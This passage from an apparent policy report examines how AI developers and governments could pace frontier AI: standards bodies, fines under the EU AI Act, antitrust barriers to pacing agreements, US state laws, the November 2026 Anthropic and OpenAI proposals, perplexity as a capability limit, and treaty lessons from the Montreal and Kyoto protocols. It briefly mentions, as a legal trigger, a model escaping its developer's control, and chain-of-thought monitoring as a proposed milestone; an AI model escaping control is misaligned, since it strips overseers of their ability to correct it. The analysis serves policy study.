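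The working group disagrees about whether the authority should test models itself. Asianet Newsable reports that some members think the government's testing centre lacks the resources to do it thoroughly. They have a point, since the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The centre is a much weaker backstop than the regulator nuclear operators faced in 1987, which could shut down a plant.

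There are also few qualified people who don't work closely with the companies. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Their expertise would help the authority write better tests. But Barnes would advise a body that decides who is qualified to audit AI companies, and METR already audits them. Christiano would help set rules for OpenAI while serving on its foundation's board.

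Voluntary membership is a bigger problem, because Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could stay out and take the members' business. The signatories of the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a November declaration, agreed to follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere among the ten companies that signed, along with six governments. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in all three of the planned authority, the White House Accord and the Paris call.

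Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety organisation, in 2023. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* notes that members had to show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint projects. The Forum's *Our mission* lists its aims as identifying best practices, supporting research and standards, and sharing information. A developer that ignores a best practice may learn less from its peers, but it can still release any model it chooses. The planned authority would go further by deciding who counts as a qualified auditor.

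Auditor qualifications could matter more if governments begin to require audits. Tam notes that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Companies covered by that requirement will want auditors whose work the state accepts. Mathur reports that Amodei wants a federal law requiring government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models. If Congress passed such a law, it could base the licences on the authority's qualifications, and a developer could no longer avoid them by refusing to join.

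### Standards that make the law easier to satisfy

The European Union already uses standards in roughly this way. Its AI Act has placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but many of those duties are broad. A company might know that it has to manage serious risks but not what proof the authorities will accept. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to provide that proof until formal European standards are ready, in August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

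Companies don't have to sign the code, but one that refuses must still obey the Act and persuade the authorities that its own approach is good enough. For example, suppose the required safety work costs 0.3 either way, and that proving it costs 0.1 under the code and 0.3 by another method. A company that doesn't sign spends an extra 0.2 and risks having officials reject its evidence, so it prefers the code whatever its rivals do.

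If the company thinks it can ignore the law, it could expect to save the whole 0.4 by skipping the safety work, so the code works only as long as the company expects the EU to enforce the Act, including through fines. Legal enforcement stops companies from skipping the work, and the code only has to offer them a less expensive way to prove they have done it.

Harmonised standards will eventually make that proof more secure. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to those it accepts. A company that follows an accepted standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

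Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models. Signatories of that chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. This commitment comes closer to restraint than most technical standards do. Each company helps set the criteria for its own decision, as under the Seoul commitments, but under the code the Commission can question a weak assessment.

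### Who benefits when the leading companies write the rules

The blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the leading companies favour safety rules because the rules will shut out competitors. It notes that every signatory of the White House Accord already has safety teams, external evaluations and board oversight of AI. If Congress turned the accord into law, those companies would comply at once, while smaller developers would have to create these from scratch. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also called the safety campaign a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies.

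Fixed costs make this a serious concern. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't monitor every user or switch off copies that other people are running, so a standard that required either would effectively ban their products.

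The leading companies may also write rules that are too weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that they accept regulation mainly when they have designed it. It cites Altman's call for a "lighter touch" and his view that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. A company that writes its own rules could make them far more expensive for everyone else to follow than for itself.

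Supporters of common standards can reply that the danger depends on a model's capabilities, not on who built it. Axios notes that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want to target the small class of frontier models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm, which would leave most small developers alone. Shared tests can also save a small company the cost of developing its own. The open-weight objection applies to some safety measures more than others. Mistral, which publishes many open-weight models, signed the Paris call even though the call includes a promise to shut down systems that go wrong.

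The criticism is strongest when a standard requires paperwork and staff that the largest companies already have. It is weaker when a standard limits how capable a model can be, as Pachocki has proposed, because the limit would stop the leaders first, though it would also protect them from being overtaken. Regular reviews that include smaller and open-weight developers would make it harder for the leaders to set the limit for their own benefit.

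## Agreements and rules that a court or regulator can enforce

A court or regulator can make a company pay for breaking an agreement even when its rivals do nothing about it. Let q be the chance that the authority catches and penalises a company that advances, and let F be the size of the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that advances while its rival holds back gains T − C, so defection stops paying when:

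q × F ≥ T − C

With T − C at 0.7, an authority that catches half of all violations needs a penalty of at least 1.4.

A law usually penalises a company for advancing whether or not its rival does the same, which removes much of the need for trust. Suppose the expected penalty, q × F, is 0.8. If its rival holds back, a company gets 2.5 by holding back too and 2.4 by advancing. If its rival advances, it gets 0.6 by holding back and 0.2 by advancing. Each company therefore does better to hold back, whatever it expects the other to do.

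A weaker law, with an expected penalty of 0.5, may lead one company to race and treat the fines as a business expense while the other complies. Holding back is still the better response to a rival that races (a payoff of 0.6 against 0.5), but racing is the better response to a rival that complies (2.7 against 2.5).

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a law like this, because it raises each company's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5. A company that expects to win the race has less reason to want it.

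### What a fine is worth in days

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. A fine can reach 3% of the provider's yearly worldwide turnover (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose a company skips required safety work to release a model early. The head start raises its turnover by 20% while it lasts, and half of the extra turnover is profit. Each day of head start then adds profit equal to a tenth of a day's normal turnover, so a certain and immediate fine of 11 days' turnover outweighs a head start of up to about 110 days. The next table also covers a company that earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU and has to leave that market for a year. For the delayed fine, the table uses the earlier monthly discount factor of 0.97.

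| Penalty | Longest head start it outweighs |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine, certain and immediate | 110 days |
| Maximum fine, 50% chance | 55 days |
| Maximum fine, 50% chance, paid three years later | 18 days |
| A year out of the EU market, 50% chance | 228 days |

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn, so a developer could lose the European market. Losing the model would also hurt European customers, which might make officials slow to use this power.

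The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 3% ceiling, and the example leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation. It also assumes that AI is the company's whole business. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so 3% of its turnover is a much larger share of what it could gain from AI. But no fine of this size would deter a company that expected its head start to become permanent.

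An order that stops a release or a training run keeps the company from making the gain that a fine would have to outweigh to deter it. But the authority has to learn of the plan in time to issue the order.

### A contract between competitors

Two AI companies could write a limit on training into a contract, and each could sue the other for crossing it. Even without competition law, the contract would be hard to enforce. American courts generally award damages for the loss a breach causes, and they refuse to enforce sums meant mainly as punishment. A company would struggle to prove how much money it lost because a rival secretly trained a larger model. If the contract required a company to forfeit a large deposit for a breach, a court might treat the forfeiture as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

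Antitrust law is the bigger obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a "pacing agreement" as competitors agreeing to restrict output. Courts condemn some such agreements "per se", without weighing their effects, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. Holland & Knight expects the case to depend on which test applies, and doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production.

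The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that a trade association could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Antitrust authorities have also acted against companies that agreed to slow down a technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could argue that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while a pacing agreement would hold back one that might endanger it. That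 is a good reason for Congress to treat the cases differently, but a judge might not do so without new legislation.

Companies that wrongly assume their agreement is legal could owe their customers three times the damage, and in a clear case executives could go to prison. Courts also don't enforce illegal contracts, so the agreement would be no more binding than a pledge.

Existing safe harbours cover only part of what a pacing agreement would do. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face only single damages. But it does not protect most agreements that restrict members' separate research, as a limit on training would. The Defense Production Act offers a defence to companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence. The government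 used the Act to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is unclear whether the Act could cover an agreement to do less of something.

Whether companies need a waiver depends on what they agree to. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that only "some forms of coordination" would need government support. Companies can admit outside evaluators, pay for joint safety research and jointly ask Congress for a law, all without agreeing to slow down. They can also slow down separately, since matching a rival's public decision is legal if there is no agreement behind it. Holland & Knight points out that a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

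Some designs fall between these cases. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that several developers could use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. A court might treat this as a safety standard and apply the rule of reason, or it might treat it as a promise among competitors to stop work. Few company lawyers would want to take that risk, because losing could mean triple damages. An informal assurance from the Justice Department wouldn't remove the risk, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue. An antitrust waiver written into law is therefore close to necessary in practice for agreements that directly limit computing power or training.

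### A deal between one company and the government

A company faces much less antitrust risk if it makes an agreement with the government instead of with its competitors. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, already makes such agreements. They can limit who sees sensitive data, and companies accept these conditions because the president could otherwise block the investment.

An AI agreement that met the legal tests for a CFIUS agreement might have the following terms:

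- **Effective:** the company shall not begin a training run above a stated size until its security passes an agreed test.
- **Verifiable:** the company shall keep records of all large computing jobs.
- **Monitorable:** a monitor approved by the government shall have continuous access to those records.
- **Enforceable:** the government may stop the run and collect a stated penalty if the company breaks these terms.

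The White House Accord contains nothing like the last of these, and Homeland Security Newswire adds that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

CFIUS's fines have not been large. In 2024, it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, its highest at the time, for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. That was well under one day of the company's revenue. The more serious threat is that CFIUS can reopen a deal after a major breach, and the president can then order the investor to sell.

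For AI, the government would need something else that companies want, and it may already have it. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. If so, a company might accept strict conditions in return for a predictable decision. But if each company negotiated secret terms, none would know whether its rivals were under the same limits, and the agreements would do little to reduce strategic uncertainty. The government could solve this by publishing the main terms and offering them to every developer.

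### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. A developer that advertised a rule against releasing models without certain safeguards and secretly broke it would be an obvious candidate for enforcement.

A company often pays little for a first violation. The FTC usually responds to a deceptive claim with an order that governs the company's conduct for 20 years, and imposes heavy penalties only if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That was about 9% of its turnover for the previous year, three times the AI Act's ceiling on fines.

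Deception law has little effect on a company that announces a change of policy before acting on it. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, so anyone who relied on the promise after that had fair warning. A promise about internal training is also harder to enforce than one about a product, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so its shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission can now sue over materially false statements to the market. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), the company repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. An investor would therefore find it difficult to claim surprise if the company favored either one.

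This kind of enforcement also penalises only companies that make promises. A developer that says nothing about pausing can't mislead anyone about it, so stricter enforcement might lead careful companies to promise less. A law that requires every company to publish its safety rules avoids that problem.

### State laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as described in the section on standards. Amodei has said that Anthropic supported all three as transparency laws, because detailed rules written too early might have missed the most important risks.

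The fines are very small relative to the revenue of the largest companies these laws cover. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Bad publicity and possible lawsuits probably deter these companies more than the fines do.

Companies also write the frameworks that bind them. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. A company can make only the minimum commitments in the document the state enforces and put more ambitious ones in the document it can change freely. Audits would reveal whether a company follows its framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass them easily.

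Two other California bills concern the auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, while SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would get some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. This protection could attract companies to certification without a large fine, but it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits, and developers would have reason to choose the most lenient certifier. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts a role for private assessors only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail.

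None of these laws sets a pace for AI development. They matter for restraint mainly because they raise the chance that someone notices a violation, which would make the penalties in a stronger law more effective.

### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed stronger rules on 30 November 2026. In the second part of his pacing essay, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that rise with capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each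 threshold.

Anthropic had already given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. The draft is much more cautious about when the government may intervene than Amodei's essay is. The table's details of the essay come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's essay | Altman and Brockman's post |
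|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules could stop | Release or use | Release, training and internal use | Progress past a capability threshold |
| Grounds | Catastrophic harm that is foreseeable and close at hand: damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt | An unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities | Safeguards not yet demonstrated |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government authority, under a clear procedure | Not specified |
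| State laws | Overrides some | Stay in force, and may be stricter in most areas | Not discussed |

The draft bill would let the government intervene only in an emergency. The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the government would have to persuade a judge before the harm occurred. Baker Botts notes that no incident reported so far has caused damage on that scale. A company could comply with the bill for years while developing AI as fast as it liked.

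Amodei's speed limit comes closer to pacing. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Suppose each generation takes 180 days to develop and depends on the previous one throughout. A 60-day wait would then slow progress by a quarter, a 90-day wait by a third, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial by about 7%. The actual slowdowns would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

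An embedded evaluator could check a waiting period more easily than most safety rules, by seeing which model the researchers use. The phrase "much more capable" is the weak point. A company could make many small improvements and claim that none was large enough to trigger the waiting period, unless the law counted their combined effect.

Critics disagree with Amodei about how much a law should forbid. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who had already called in September for mandatory liability and criminal penalties. Criminal penalties can deter executives who would risk a fine of 3% of turnover, because shareholders pay a company's fines but executives serve their own prison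 sentences. They could also discourage executives from reporting accidents.

Testing requirements need an agency that can test models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require a government test before release. Under that proposal, the testers could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. An overworked agency would therefore let untested models through, and the government's current testing centre is small enough to make this a real risk. Amodei's version would let the authorities stop a model, but they would still need enough staff to know when to do so.

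Congress has passed none of this. Democrats take control in January 2027, which may help, but President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow the United States down. He could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### A limit needs a measure

A court can enforce a capability limit only if it can tell when a company has crossed it. Altman and Brockman propose measuring capability with perplexity, combined with other evaluations, and call perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ". Pachocki also wants to use it for industry limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

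The logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI publishes, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. A perplexity of 2.2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction causes new abilities to appear. He also concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before answering. And nobody knows the lowest possible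 score, and tiny improvements near it could bring large jumps in intelligence.

The way a company divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total prediction error of 20. One divides the passage into 25 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 20 and scores 1.0. Only the first would violate a rule against scoring below 0.9. A regulator could fix this by measuring error per character on a secret text that it chose.

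A more serious gap is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly three years of progress, most of which came from later training and reasoning. A binding limit would also encourage companies to put even more effort into the methods it didn't measure. Perplexity might still work as one trigger alongside others, such as tests of hacking ability and a cap on training compute.

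The condition for moving past a limit is also unsettled. OpenAI wants moving past the first limit to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki has suggested a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as the milestone, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not say how anyone would measure that milestone or who would verify it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the wider plan a "high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot.

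The two proposals would work better together, because Amodei describes an authority that could stop a model but gives no number for it to apply, and Altman and Brockman suggest a measure without an authority to enforce it. Congress could first grant the power to stop a model and let the regulator choose and revise the measures, as Congress does with limits on many pollutants.

### What about foreign rivals?

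The main objection to all these laws is that they bind domestic companies and let foreign ones take the lead. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A country can apply its rules to foreign rivals that sell there. If the United States set release standards, a Chinese company would have to meet the same ones as an American company to sell to American customers. The EU already applies its rules to American developers. But no American regulator can inspect a training run in China, and a rule on sales doesn't cover a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use.

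Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to stop Chinese users from remotely renting computing power in data centres. He also wants companies to protect their weights and research secrets, and to prevent distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. These measures don't need China's consent. Better security also makes sense even for those who oppose pacing, because a country that races ahead speeds up its rival too if its best model is stolen.

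If Chinese developers kept their current speed, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead, the low end of Amodei's estimate, and the rule would impose another wait with every generation. The lead could absorb one delay, but repeated delays would work only if foreign progress slowed too. It might, because developers that learn by copying the leader would have less to copy. How long a leader that slows down can stay ahead also depends on computing power and algorithms, which a later section covers.

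Export controls may also make it harder to get China to agree to slow down. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China would be foolish to accept a joint limit on self-improving AI while the United States restricted its access to chips. By this argument, better algorithms are China's one chance to catch up, and the limit would remove that chance while leaving America's hardware advantage in place. LawAI therefore proposes a trade in which the United States lifts the restrictions and both countries slow down.

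Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while seeking China's cooperation on safety. If LawAI is right, that could work for small steps such as an incident hotline, but not for a shared limit on pace. The controls would still give the United States something to offer, because it can only lift restrictions it has imposed.

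## Treaties: who must join

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and many treaties let members leave after giving notice. A government that wants rival states to hold back on AI must therefore offer terms that each of them prefers to staying out. Economists have studied this problem most closely for cross-border pollution, where every country gains from the others' cuts but would rather not pay for its own.

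### Why large gains can leave a treaty with few members

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce and found that they achieve little when many countries share the problem. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he added that a self-enforcing treaty can get all of the world's roughly 200 countries to cooperate fully only when the gains from doing so are small.

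Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their pollution. Each country's cut costs it 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten. No country cuts alone, because it would pay 5 to get back 2. Countries that sign a treaty make cuts if their total benefit exceeds their total cost. Two members would each get 4 for a cost of 5, so they don't cut, but three would each get 6, so they do.

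If one of the three members left, the other two would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its net gain of 1, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 6 from the others' cuts without cutting anything itself. If it joined, it would get 8 but lose 5 by cutting, for a net gain of 3, so it stays out. The table shows how the result changes with the benefit of each cut.

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Members | Total gain if all ten cut | Total gain under the treaty |
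|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 4 | 2 | 350 | 70 |

When each cut is worth more, cutting is worthwhile for a smaller group, and more countries can let that group do the cutting. At a benefit of 0.55, cutting is worthwhile only if all ten countries take part. No country can then leave without ending the treaty, but members gain little from it.

A treaty can attract more members by requiring less of each. At a benefit of 2, ten countries that each made 40% of the full cut would gain 60 in total, compared with 45 if three countries each made the full cut. Barrett showed in *Consensus Treaties* (2002) that a treaty with many members can be self-enforcing if it requires little of each, even where a more demanding one would not be.

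AI differs from pollution in two ways that have opposite effects on a country's incentive to join a treaty. A country that refuses to limit emissions saves money, but one that refuses to limit AI may also take the lead, so it has more to gain by staying out. But pollution cuts help even if some countries don't make them, while a single state that keeps racing to build AI might cause the catastrophe the others are trying to prevent. A pause without that state is much less useful to the others, so they are more likely to abandon it, and the state can't count on benefiting from their restraint without joining.

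### What a good compliance record proves

In 1993, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time, even when nobody threatens to punish them. In their view, states usually fall short because the wording is vague, they lack money or expertise, or changes take time. They recommended clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help.

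George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because they choose treaties that require little change. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, a state gains 0.7 a month by breaking an agreement to hold back completely. If an agreement required a tenth as much restraint and the payoffs shrank in proportion, the state would gain only 0.07 a month by breaking it, and fear of embarrassment might be enough to stop it. So even if every state complied with the weak agreement, that would be poor evidence of how they would behave under the strong one.

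The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, fits this argument. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took full part met their emissions limits, nine of them using credits from other countries. But formerly communist countries met theirs easily because their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s, and world carbon dioxide emissions grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

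The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supports the case for practical help backed by pressure. In 1995, Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they would miss the deadline. Other members arranged funding but also restricted Russia's exports of these chemicals, and Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000. For AI, help would be useful to a state that has no inspectors able to audit a data centre. It wouldn't address a superpower secretly training a banned model, because that state already has the expertise to comply.

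### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and the world phased out CFCs by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* cites Røgeberg and colleagues' judgement that Kyoto was "a largely ineffective treaty".

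| | Montreal | Kyoto | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with non-members | Bans on trade in the chemicals and many products containing them | No restrictions | Refusing chips, cloud computing or market access |
| Minimum participation | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | No limits until the United States and China have both joined |
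| Payments to poorer states | A fund for the extra cost of complying | Payments for individual projects | Shared technology or access to models |
| Substitutes | Available or in sight | Expensive at the time | Older or narrower AI systems |
| Changing the limits | A two-thirds vote | A new amendment for each period | Regular votes on capability or computing limits |

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that Montreal's trade bans kept companies from moving to a non-member country and selling their products back to members. The bans also gave countries a reason to join. In the ten-country example, a country that joins pays 5 and gets back 2 from its own cut, so joining costs it 3. Suppose each member cuts off trade worth 0.5 to every outsider. An outsider loses only 1.5 when there are three members, so it stays out, but it loses 3.5 when there are seven, so it joins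 and the rest do too. Once all ten are members, a country that left would save 3 but lose 4.5. *Earth stewardship* describes such a change as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, where a country wants to do its part if enough others do.

A minimum-participation rule helps a treaty reach that point. In the example, the first few countries would not want to join one by one, but they risk nothing by ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when seven have done so. Such a rule can't explain Montreal's success by itself, because Kyoto had one too. Kyoto's threshold was 55% of the industrialised countries' emissions, and the United States produced about 36%, so the treaty could take effect without the largest emitter, as it did in 2005.

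Poorer countries had little reason to give up cheap refrigeration. Montreal gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed on a fund to cover the added cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Under Kyoto, poorer countries could earn money from projects that reduced emissions without having to accept limits on their own emissions.

The two treaties also differed in their costs and benefits for the United States. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites American government estimates that Montreal would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits. The same cuts would have been worth far more than they cost even if no other country had acted. For Kyoto, the paper cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits.

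The Montreal Protocol's first limits were modest, requiring industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind every member without another ratification. Members agreed on a full phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol's limits for 2013 to 2020 needed an amendment that countries had to ratify, and it took effect on the last day of 2020.

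*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* draws on earlier research to list three things a climate treaty must reward: joining with a deep commitment, staying in, and complying. The Kyoto Protocol did poorly on all three. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and it never faced the penalty.

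Researchers disagree about what contributed most to the Montreal Protocol's success. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, credit equity, flexibility and accountability, while Barrett gives more weight to the trade restrictions. The low cost of acting probably explains why rich countries started, since the United States stood to gain even by acting alone. The trade bans and the fund better explain why almost every other country followed. The voting rule then allowed the parties to tighten the treaty's initially modest requirements.

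### What a state could lose by staying out of an AI treaty

Withholding chips is the closest AI counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that much of the supply chain depends on American design software. Members of an AI treaty could also refuse to rent computing power to outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whole countries. Members could then refuse to sell specialised hardware to an uncertified country or to buy goods made with its AI.

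These measures would put heavy pressure on a country that needs the members' chips or customers, but much less on the United States or China, which each have a huge market and their own AI industry. The United States has already imposed part of the penalty on China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Signing would therefore not free China from these restrictions unless the treaty included relief, as in the trade that LawAI proposes.

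That offer may also lose value. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

The comparison between AI and earlier weapons is weakest on substitutes. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers did not need the biological weapons they banned in 1972, because they had nuclear weapons. The United States gave up most missile defences by treaty the same year, when they barely worked, and left that treaty once the defences looked more promising. Older or narrower AI systems might provide most of AI's economic benefits, but a government that expects the best system to decide a war won't see them as a substitute.

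Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation has more historical support. Under this approach, a few powers keep a technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the states they exclude. Great powers find this easier to accept because it preserves their advantage. It would reduce the number of racers, but the United States and China could still race each other.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

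A leading state can also make restraint attractive to the state behind it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that the leader share some of its discoveries if the trailing state agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

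In one model, two states accumulate knowledge without knowing when the next breakthrough will come. Some discoveries turn out to harm both, and the first state to develop transformative AI gains an advantage at the other's expense.

Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop racing when offering money would not. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and a laggard cannot catch up once it is more than a year behind. If the leader pays the laggard over time to stop, then after about six months its lead exceeds a year and it no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

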